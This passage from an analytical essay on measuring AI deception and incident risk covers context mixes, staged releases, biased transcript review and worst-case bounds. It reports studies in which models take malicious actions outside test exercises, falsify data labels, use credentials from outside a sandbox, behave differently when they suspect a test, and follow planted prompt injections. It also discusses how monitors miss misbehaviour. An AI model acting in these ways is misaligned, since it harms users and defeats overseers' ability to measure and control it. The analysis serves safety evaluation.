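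For the model that halves every rate, the replay gives 14.45 incidents per million tasks. Suppose the limit implies that at most 0.2% of tasks will change context. In the worst case, they all move from chat, where the new rate is 5 per million, to unsupervised runs, where it is 5,000 per million, and the total rises to about 24.4. In the best case, all existing unsupervised runs move to chat and the total falls to about 9.4. Both totals are below the old model's 28.9, so the developer can know before the release that the new model has a lower risk. If 0.3% of tasks can move, the worst case is 29.4 and the developer no longer has this guarantee. The decision therefore depends on whether the limit is above or below 0.29% of tasks.

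Jagadeesan and colleagues use such bounds to rule out models without releasing them. If the most favourable estimate for one candidate is 35 incidents and the least favourable estimate for another is 24, the developer never has to release the first. Their algorithm releases models spread across the range of possibilities and discards candidates as the bounds tighten. In the worst case, however, halving the remaining gap to the best model takes about 2^(d+2) times as many releases, where d is the number of independent ways models can differ. That is 8 times as many for one adjustable setting and about 4,000 times as many for ten. An AI company could use the method to tune how often an agent asks for approval, but not to search through whole language models.

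The harder problem is the limit itself, because it is unclear what distance to use for a language model. The standard theory measures distance between the models' parameters, the numbers learned in training. But two neural networks with very different parameters can give identical answers, for instance when one is a copy of the other with two internal units swapped along with all their connections. A tiny change to a few parameters can also change a network's behaviour a lot. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures distance between predictions instead, arguing that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters.

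This is a clear improvement, but their version of the limit compares two mixes by a measure that becomes infinite if one contains a situation that the other lacks. It therefore excludes the case where a company launches a public inbox agent together with its new model. Their test case is a simulation in which people can change a few details and try again after a classifier rejects their applications or posts, which is a much narrower response than finding new work for an AI agent.

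Users can also respond abruptly to a small change in behaviour. In the earlier example, checking a session costs the user $1 and a deception costs $150, so the user stops checking once the model deceives people in fewer than about 1 in 150 unsupervised tasks. If all coders had the same costs, an improvement from 1 in 140 to 1 in 160 would move all their sessions to unsupervised use at once, and no reasonable limit would hold. Real users have different costs, which smooths out the jump, but a company-wide policy can bring the jump back, for example when an IT department approves unsupervised runs for everyone on the same day.

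Past releases provide some evidence that the mix moves moderately. In OpenAI's consumer chats, replaying old conversations instead of new ones changed no measured rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. For a minor update, a reasonable working assumption is that the mix will shift no more than the most it has shifted after any earlier release. But ε has to cover the largest response that could occur, and a handful of similar releases is a poor sample for estimating a maximum.

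### From existing users to future ones

A developer's first observations usually come from a small group, such as early testers. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a group can reveal about everyone else when both respond to the model. In one example, a company tries out a new route-planning model in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. If the company counts m drivers in its sample of n who changed route because of the predictions, then m/n estimates the response rate in the whole population.

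Their bounds on a model's error among future users grow with m/n, the share of test users who respond to the model. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because a model that alters the behaviour of half its test users leaves little data on how people behave without its influence. In an example using German employment records, 1,816 of 60,147 job seekers changed in at least one recorded respect within 14 days, a response rate of 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the wider population would then exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3, and 0.29 of that margin came from the response rate. On the scale they use, a model that always answered "50%" would score about 0.69, so the guarantee is loose even when only 3% of people respond.

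The bounds are loose because they allow for a case where people in the sample act as the model predicted and the rest of the population does the opposite. For example, San Francisco's drivers might follow the app while everyone else avoids its routes. This seems unlikely for most products, but milder versions are easy to imagine. The first users of an AI agent may be enthusiasts who check its work, while later users may turn it on because their employer told them to, and then approve everything it does.

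Rodemann and colleagues also advise that a developer who doesn't know how people respond gets the best guarantee for new users from the first version of the model, fitted before any feedback. The developer should use later data, which the feedback has altered, to estimate how strongly people respond. An AI company following this advice would keep a fixed reference model and use each round of testing mainly to measure the shift.

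All of this assumes that the sample was drawn at random from the population. People who volunteer for early access are not a random sample, and even a random sample of existing users would miss any customers who would use the new model but would never have used the old one.

### Staged releases

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to some users before others. If the developer picks the first users at random, both groups experience the same holidays, news events and product changes. Any difference between their mixes, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of the model. Suppose the share of unsupervised runs rises from 0.1% to 0.25% among people with the new model and to 0.2% among people who still have the old one. Two thirds of the rise in the first group would have happened without the new model. The developer can't learn this from the logs of a single model, or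 by comparing volunteers for the new model with other users, since the volunteers probably already had plans for it.

An experiment of this kind also measures each model on the mix that model brings about, so it can find the third version in the table above, which retraining would miss. Lee and Zrnic use this in a procedure where the developer splits the population in half, gives each half a slightly different model, compares the risks, and moves toward the safer half's model. Over repeated rounds, this approaches the optimal model instead of the stable one, provided that risk varies smoothly with a single lowest point and outside conditions don't change too fast.

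In the fleet example, suppose a randomly chosen 5% of users get the model that halves every rate. By week four, unsupervised runs have grown from 0.1% to 0.4% of this group's tasks, replacing supervised coding. This is the same mix as in the earlier example where coders stopped supervising 3,000 sessions a day, so the group has 29.3 incidents per million tasks, compared with 28.9 for users who kept the old model. A developer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the new model is about as safe as the old one and release it to everyone.

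The totals match because a fall of 14.45 from the better model happens to cancel a rise of about 14.85 from the shift in the mix. The fall is complete, but the rise may have only begun. If the share reaches 1%, risk doubles to 59. That will happen in week 12 if the share keeps growing by the same amount each week, or during week seven if it keeps doubling every two weeks. If growth stops at 0.45%, risk will level off at about 32. The weekly figures can show whether growth is steady or doubling, but neither pattern shows when it will stop.

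The mix is also much easier to measure than the risk. The 5% group generates 350,000 tasks a week, which include about ten incidents, give or take three, and about 1,400 unsupervised runs, compared with about 350 such runs in an equally large group on the old model. This fourfold growth would be obvious within days, long before there were enough incidents to judge the risk. The true margins are wider than these counts suggest, because a few heavy users may account for many of the runs. A developer would therefore do well to set a limit on the share of unsupervised runs in advance and pause the release if the share crosses it, without waiting for incidents.

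Random assignment doesn't help with responses that happen only at full scale. Attackers are the clearest case. Suppose it costs $5,000 to work out an attack on the new model, and that at full release the attack would succeed 30 times in a month, earning $500 each time. The attack is worth $15,000 at full release but only $750 when 5% of users have the model. An attacker with these costs would lose money until the model reached a third of users, so no such attacks would show up in the staged release. The only attacks that would show up are instructions already planted on the web, which cost nothing more to aim at a new model.

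This also happens without hostile intent. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a traffic app's influence is roughly proportional to its number of users. If a navigation company sends 1% of a concert crowd down the country road, the road stays clear and the new app looks excellent.

Users in the two groups also affect each other. Programmers on the new model may persuade colleagues on the old one to stop reviewing every step, and an agent running the old model may read files that the new one wrote. If this raises the share of unsupervised runs in the comparison group from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer will measure an effect of 0.2 percentage points instead of the true 0.3. Assigning whole companies instead of individuals would keep most of these contacts inside one group, but it would also leave far fewer independent units to compare, and one large customer could strongly affect the result.

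Slow adaptation is harder to design around. In the basic distribution map, the mix depends only on the model, but Rodemann and colleagues use a version in which tomorrow's mix also depends on today's. That is closer to how people behave, since a programmer may need weeks to trust an agent and a company may need months to connect it to its systems. Four weeks of data cover only the start of that process. The developer could keep a small group on the old model for a year, but by then it would probably have released several newer models, and the group would be using a product that nobody else had.

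A developer can supplement what it learns about attackers from a release by running its own adaptive attacks on the new model. Learning how users respond takes time, and there is no obvious substitute for it. Slower releases allow more time, but they hurt the company and the customers who would have benefited from the better model.

### Incidents where people look for them

Any comparison of releases relies on incident counts, and reviewers find incidents only where they look. The weights largely avoid this problem because developers can count every task in the logs, but the deception rates depend on which tasks reviewers check. If past incidents decide where reviewers look next, reviewers can keep finding incidents in the same situations and miss those elsewhere, which makes the earlier pattern seem confirmed.

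Police forces have the same difficulty with software that predicts where crime will happen. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

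When the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run proportions don't reliably reflect this, because they depend on the starting balls and on luck. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, from all red to all black. The result is worse when the rates differ. If the crime rate is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second. Ensign and colleagues repeated this with figures for drug crime in Oakland. The simulated urn sent all patrols to the district with more drug crime, which should have received 56.7% of them.

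Reports from residents help because they arrive whether or not an officer is present, but in the urn model they reduce the bias without removing it. Suppose one district has a crime rate of 10% and the other 30%, and the police give equal weight to residents' reports and their own discoveries. The first district has a quarter of the crime but gets only about 18% of patrols under the model's formula.

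For an AI developer, the districts are deployment contexts and the patrols are reviewers reading transcripts. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 transcripts a day, 900 from unsupervised runs and 100 from another context, because past incidents were split nine to one. Even if the deception rate is 1% in both, they will find nine incidents in the first and one in the second. The new incidents have the same split as the old ones, so reviewers will divide the next day's reading the same way.

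The correction gives a discovery less weight the more closely people were looking. Ensign and colleagues drop each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols its district received. In simulations with a real policing program, the filtered records led to roughly the right division of patrols, though the results remained noisy. In the example, the developer would discard nine in ten of the incidents from unsupervised runs and one in ten of the others. This leaves an average of 0.9 a day from each group, which correctly shows equal rates. An analyst who wants to keep all the data can instead divide each count by the number of transcripts read, a method that survey statisticians have used since the 1950s.

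Neither version works for a context that nobody checks, because there are no discoveries to reweight, so the developer needs some random checks in every context. These take little work where they matter most. The fleet's public inbox handles ten tasks a day, so one person could read them all, and 50 random checks a day of the unsupervised runs would find an incident about every other day. In chat, where the incident rate is 1 in 100,000, human reviewers would find almost nothing, and the developer has to rely on automated graders.

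The correction also assumes that reviewers notice the same proportion of incidents in every context. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if discoveries and reports don't track the true crime rate. Deception poses a similar problem because its victims often don't know about it, and so can't report it. User reports are likely to be scarcest for unsupervised runs. OpenAI's test of its own monitor showed that automated graders can also miss kinds of misbehaviour that their instructions don't list.

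Uneven attention can also distort the results of a staged release, because developers naturally watch a new model more closely than the one it replaces. If reviewers read 10% of the new model's transcripts and 2% of the old model's, they will find about five times as many incidents per million tasks for the new model, even if the two are equally safe. Reading the same randomly chosen share of each model's transcripts avoids this. Hiding from reviewers which model wrote each transcript also helps, although the style may give it away.

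## Bounds that need few or no frequencies

Replays, attacker models and staged releases help a developer estimate the weights that a new model will bring about. The developer can also calculate an upper bound on the risk in case those estimates are wrong. The bound is higher when the calculation assumes less about the weights.

### How far a shift can raise the risk

Suppose that at most a share d of all tasks changes context after a release. The worst a moving task can do is leave the context with the lowest deception rate for the one with the highest, so the new risk per task is at most

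R_old mix + d × (r_max − r_min)

Here R_old mix is the new model's risk on the old mix, which a replay can estimate, and r_max and r_min are the new model's highest and lowest deception rates. For the model that halves every rate in the invented fleet, the replay gives 14.45 incidents per million tasks, and the rates run from 5 to 5,000 per million. If up to 0.9% of tasks can move, the ceiling is 14.45 + 0.009 × 4,995, or about 59.4 per million. When coders moved exactly that many tasks from supervised coding to unsupervised runs, the total was 59. The ceiling is close to this because the total would have been nearly the same if the tasks had come from chat instead.

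To find d for a past release, the developer adds up the increases in the context weights. Sessions moving in opposite directions cancel out, so d is zero if 1,000 move each way. New work can also raise d. If coders kept all their supervised sessions and started 9,000 extra unsupervised runs, d would be 0.89%, and the ceiling of 59.0 per million would again be just above the true figure of 58.9.

### Choosing the set of possible mixes

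A limit on d defines an uncertainty set like the one in the two-target example, but made up of context weights. Distributionally robust optimisation finds the mix in the set that is worst for each candidate model, then picks the model whose worst case is least bad:

choose m to minimise [ the maximum, over all w in W, of Σ (w × r(m)) ]

where W is the uncertainty set. Brown and Cox note that if the set contains only one distribution, the rule becomes ordinary expected-loss reasoning. If the set contains every possible mix, the maximum is the highest rate in any context. Other sets fall in between, as the table shows for the halved-rate model.

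| What the developer assumes about the new mix | Ceiling, incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|
| It is the same as the old mix | 14.45 |
| At most 0.9% of tasks change context | 59.4 |
| No context's share grows more than tenfold | 99.5 |
| Nothing | 5,000 |

For the original model, the ceiling with no assumptions is 10,000 per million.

The tenfold limit allows a large shift in the mix. Its worst case is a fleet with 99% supervised coding, 1% unsupervised runs and no chat. But it is too strict in one respect, because it excludes the public inbox agent, which had no share of the old traffic. The limit on d, however, allows tasks to move to a new context, as long as r_max covers the rate there.

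The choice of set can also change which model has the lower ceiling. The third version from the staged-release example deceives people 60% as often as the old model but keeps coders reviewing its work. If the developer uses the same set for both candidates, the halved-rate model always has the lower ceiling, because its rate is lower in every context. But the two models affect users differently, so each needs its own set. If the halved-rate model could shift 0.9% of tasks, its ceiling is 59.4, and the third version has a lower ceiling as long as it shifts less than 0.7%. A developer who is confident that the third version would shift less than 0.5% doesn't need a more precise figure because, as Brown and Cox point out, information has no value if it can't change a decision.

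### Searching for the highest rate

Every ceiling in the table except the first depends on r_max, which the developer has to estimate by searching for situations in which the model fails. The highest failure rate found so far is only a lower limit on r_max.

In the earlier example, a bad 5% of unsupervised runs failed 20% of the time. The halved-rate model would fail in 10% of those runs. A developer who discovered this would have to raise r_max from 5,000 to 100,000 per million, and the ceiling for a 0.9% shift would rise from 59.4 to about 914 per million, although neither the model nor the traffic had changed. The only upper limit on r_max that needs no search is 100%, which gives a ceiling of about 9,000 per million, too high to help with a decision.

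The highest rate testers find can depend heavily on which situations they test. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a developer who had tested only coding would have put the highest rate at zero. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

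The wording of a task can matter as much as the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which Astra worked on simulated hacking challenges with internet access apparently left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A tester who used the clearer instructions would have measured a rate 30 times lower.

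A developer can also miss failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three cases of unauthorised access it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It later discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about the past, but it can't show what the models would do in new situations.

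Even in the right situation, a test may underestimate the rate of bad behaviour if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least six out of ten for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts. A score that high means the model treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Cheema argues that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

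### When tests find no failures

Testers who find no failures can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random, independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, for example, the monitor gave none of Astra's responses its highest severity rating, which it reserves for misbehaviour that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three gives a ceiling of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such responses. If the monitor would catch only half of them, the ceiling doubles to about 1 in 9,000.

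The ceiling holds only for the mix that the testers sampled. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task on AI welfare and checked whether it falsified data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified no labels, so the rule gives a ceiling of 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, or 0.17%, about 11 times the ceiling.

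Rare contexts cause the same problem in the fleet. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 random tasks and finds no incidents, which gives a ceiling of 1,000 incidents per million tasks. Only about three of those tasks are unsupervised runs, and three clean runs are compatible with a deception rate of up to 63%. If that were the true rate and unsupervised runs grew to 1% of tasks, they alone would cause 6,300 incidents per million tasks.

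The developer can remove the dependence on the weights by running 3,000 tests in each of the three contexts. If the model passes all 9,000, the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 applies to every mix of the three, because a context with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing its 3,000 tests. This triples the number of tests, and the tasks within each context still have to resemble real ones. The ceiling doesn't cover attackers, who would look for the least typical tasks.

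### Averages against worst cases

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on averages. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) illustrates its method with the vision system that triggers a car's emergency brakes. A regulator limits the total probability of failure, for example to the one in a billion per operating hour used in aerospace. Developers then divide that limit among the ways the system can fail. Each failure counts in proportion to its exposure weight, an estimate of how often the car meets the condition that causes it. This gives developers an engineering target for each condition.

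Weights of this kind suit brakes fairly well, because fog doesn't become more common when a car can detect obstacles through it. Drivers who trust their brakes may go out in fog more often, though. The limit is hard to verify by testing because, by the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues instead that evidence about alignment should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, because a system can perform very well on average and still have rare, severe failures. Adversaries will cause some of these outcomes on purpose. The paper gives the example of nuclear regulators, who require several layers of protection and continuous checks on the assumptions behind a safety case, rather than judging safety by expected outcomes.

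An average can include attackers as another weighted group, as in the earlier attacker-share formula, but nobody knows their weight in advance, and it depends on the model. For the halved-rate model, total incidents rise from 14.45 to about 64 per million as attackers' share of tasks rises from zero to 1%. The average is then a range, and its upper end depends mostly on a guess about attackers.

Judging models by their worst cases is also difficult, because almost every useful model fails somewhere. In the repeated-sampling test from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the best of five models gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests, and the worst did so for 99.5%. A rule that a model must never give a harmful answer would ban all five.

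Two models can also have the same highest rate but cause different numbers of incidents. Making chat and supervised coding perfectly safe would cut the old model's incidents by almost two thirds, as calculated earlier, but its highest rate would stay the same.

Defenders of worst-case assessment can reply that they needn't demand perfection, because they can limit the attacker's effort and compare models at that limit. OpenAI does this in its jailbreak tests, where a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. However, the ranking may depend on the limit. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but this reversed after 1,000 samples per request. Choosing the limit means guessing how hard attackers will try, so worst-case assessors also have to make assumptions about behaviour.

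Worst-case rules can also limit the damage instead of the failure rate, for example by withholding passwords from agents that read public messages, as Nakibly and Babo advise. This seems to me the best answer to the objection that such rules forbid everything, though it works only for jobs an agent can do with little power.

The nuclear comparison supports combining the two approaches. *Epistemic Norms* says that nuclear regulators also quantify the remaining risk and analyze its uncertainty. Averages work well for small, reversible harms that a company can compensate, because a good week can offset a bad one, but they work badly for harms that nobody could accept even once.

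### How laboratories report the two kinds of rate

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports rates for ordinary and adversarial conditions. The figures below compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in replayed internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Planted instructions succeed within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Unintended outcomes in adversarial workplace tasks, with the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
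| Model tries to get round a barrier after a warning | 64% | 19% |

Astra did better in every row, but the improvement ranges from about a half to more than two thirds. OpenAI says that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average production traffic. The card's safety, robustness and alignment sections give ordinary and adversarial results without combining them.

The rows are hard to combine because they count different things. Leaving severity aside, successful injections would be as common as serious coding flags if about one task in 135 faced an attacker who made 15 attempts. The card can't show what share of tasks face such an attacker, because the testers planted the attacks.

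A single score could also hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, but reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on the company's automated audit. Whether the model was safer overall depends on how much weight each result gets.

Anthropic gives an overall assessment of risk in its August 2026 risk report, but in words. It makes separate claims about known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive or appears only in certain contexts, and deliberately engineered misalignment. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It also considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company.

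This approach covers dangers that have no measurable rate, but outsiders can't recalculate the result with different weights. In their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using only the company's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

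### A report with three lines

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating systems that choose which tasks to automate and which to pass to a person, recommends sampling from real use and adding separate groups of adversarial, shifted and high-severity cases. It argues that none of the items in its reporting list is exotic and that their importance comes from reporting them together. A developer could do something similar for deception by giving each source of incidents its own line, method and range. For the halved-rate model, the report might look like this:

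| Source of incidents | Method | Range, incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Replay on the old mix, then allow up to 0.9% of tasks to change context | 9 to 59 |
| Attackers | Adaptive attacks on every context they can reach, multiplied by 0 to 10,000 attack tasks a day | 0 to 50, or more if attackers find a weaker spot than the testers did |
| Situations that agents create | 6,000 complete test runs with no deception after an agent widened its own access, multiplied by up to 10,000 real runs a day | 0 to 5 |

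The last range comes from the rule of three. With only 600 test runs, it would be 0 to 50, so the developer can narrow this line by running more tests. More tests won't narrow the attackers' line as much, because most of its uncertainty is about how many people will attack. To narrow the ordinary line, the developer needs to learn how users respond, which requires a staged release.

Developers already publish some of the figures needed for the agents' line. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. To forecast escapes in deployment, the developer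 also has to know how often real tasks put an agent in such a position. If that happens in one run in 1,000, the forecast is 31 escapes per million runs, and if it happens in one in 100, the forecast is 310.

How often an agent has wider access depends partly on the agent itself. In OpenAI's replay, Astra received fewer flags overall than Sol, but more for searching for credentials. An agent that searches for credentials more often will probably gain wider access more often, so developers should measure this behaviour even when the searching itself does no harm.

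The three lines can overlap. If a planted instruction makes an agent collect passwords and then lie about it, the incident could count under attackers or agents. Counting each incident under whatever started it avoids double counting, and would put this one under attackers. The ranges can also rise together, since more unsupervised runs would increase both ordinary incidents and those that agents cause. The upper ends add up to 114 incidents a day, which is a ceiling under these assumptions, not a forecast.

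The developer should set a separate limit for each line before the release. With only one limit on the total, a fall in minor chat deceptions could hide an equal rise in attacks that steal passwords.
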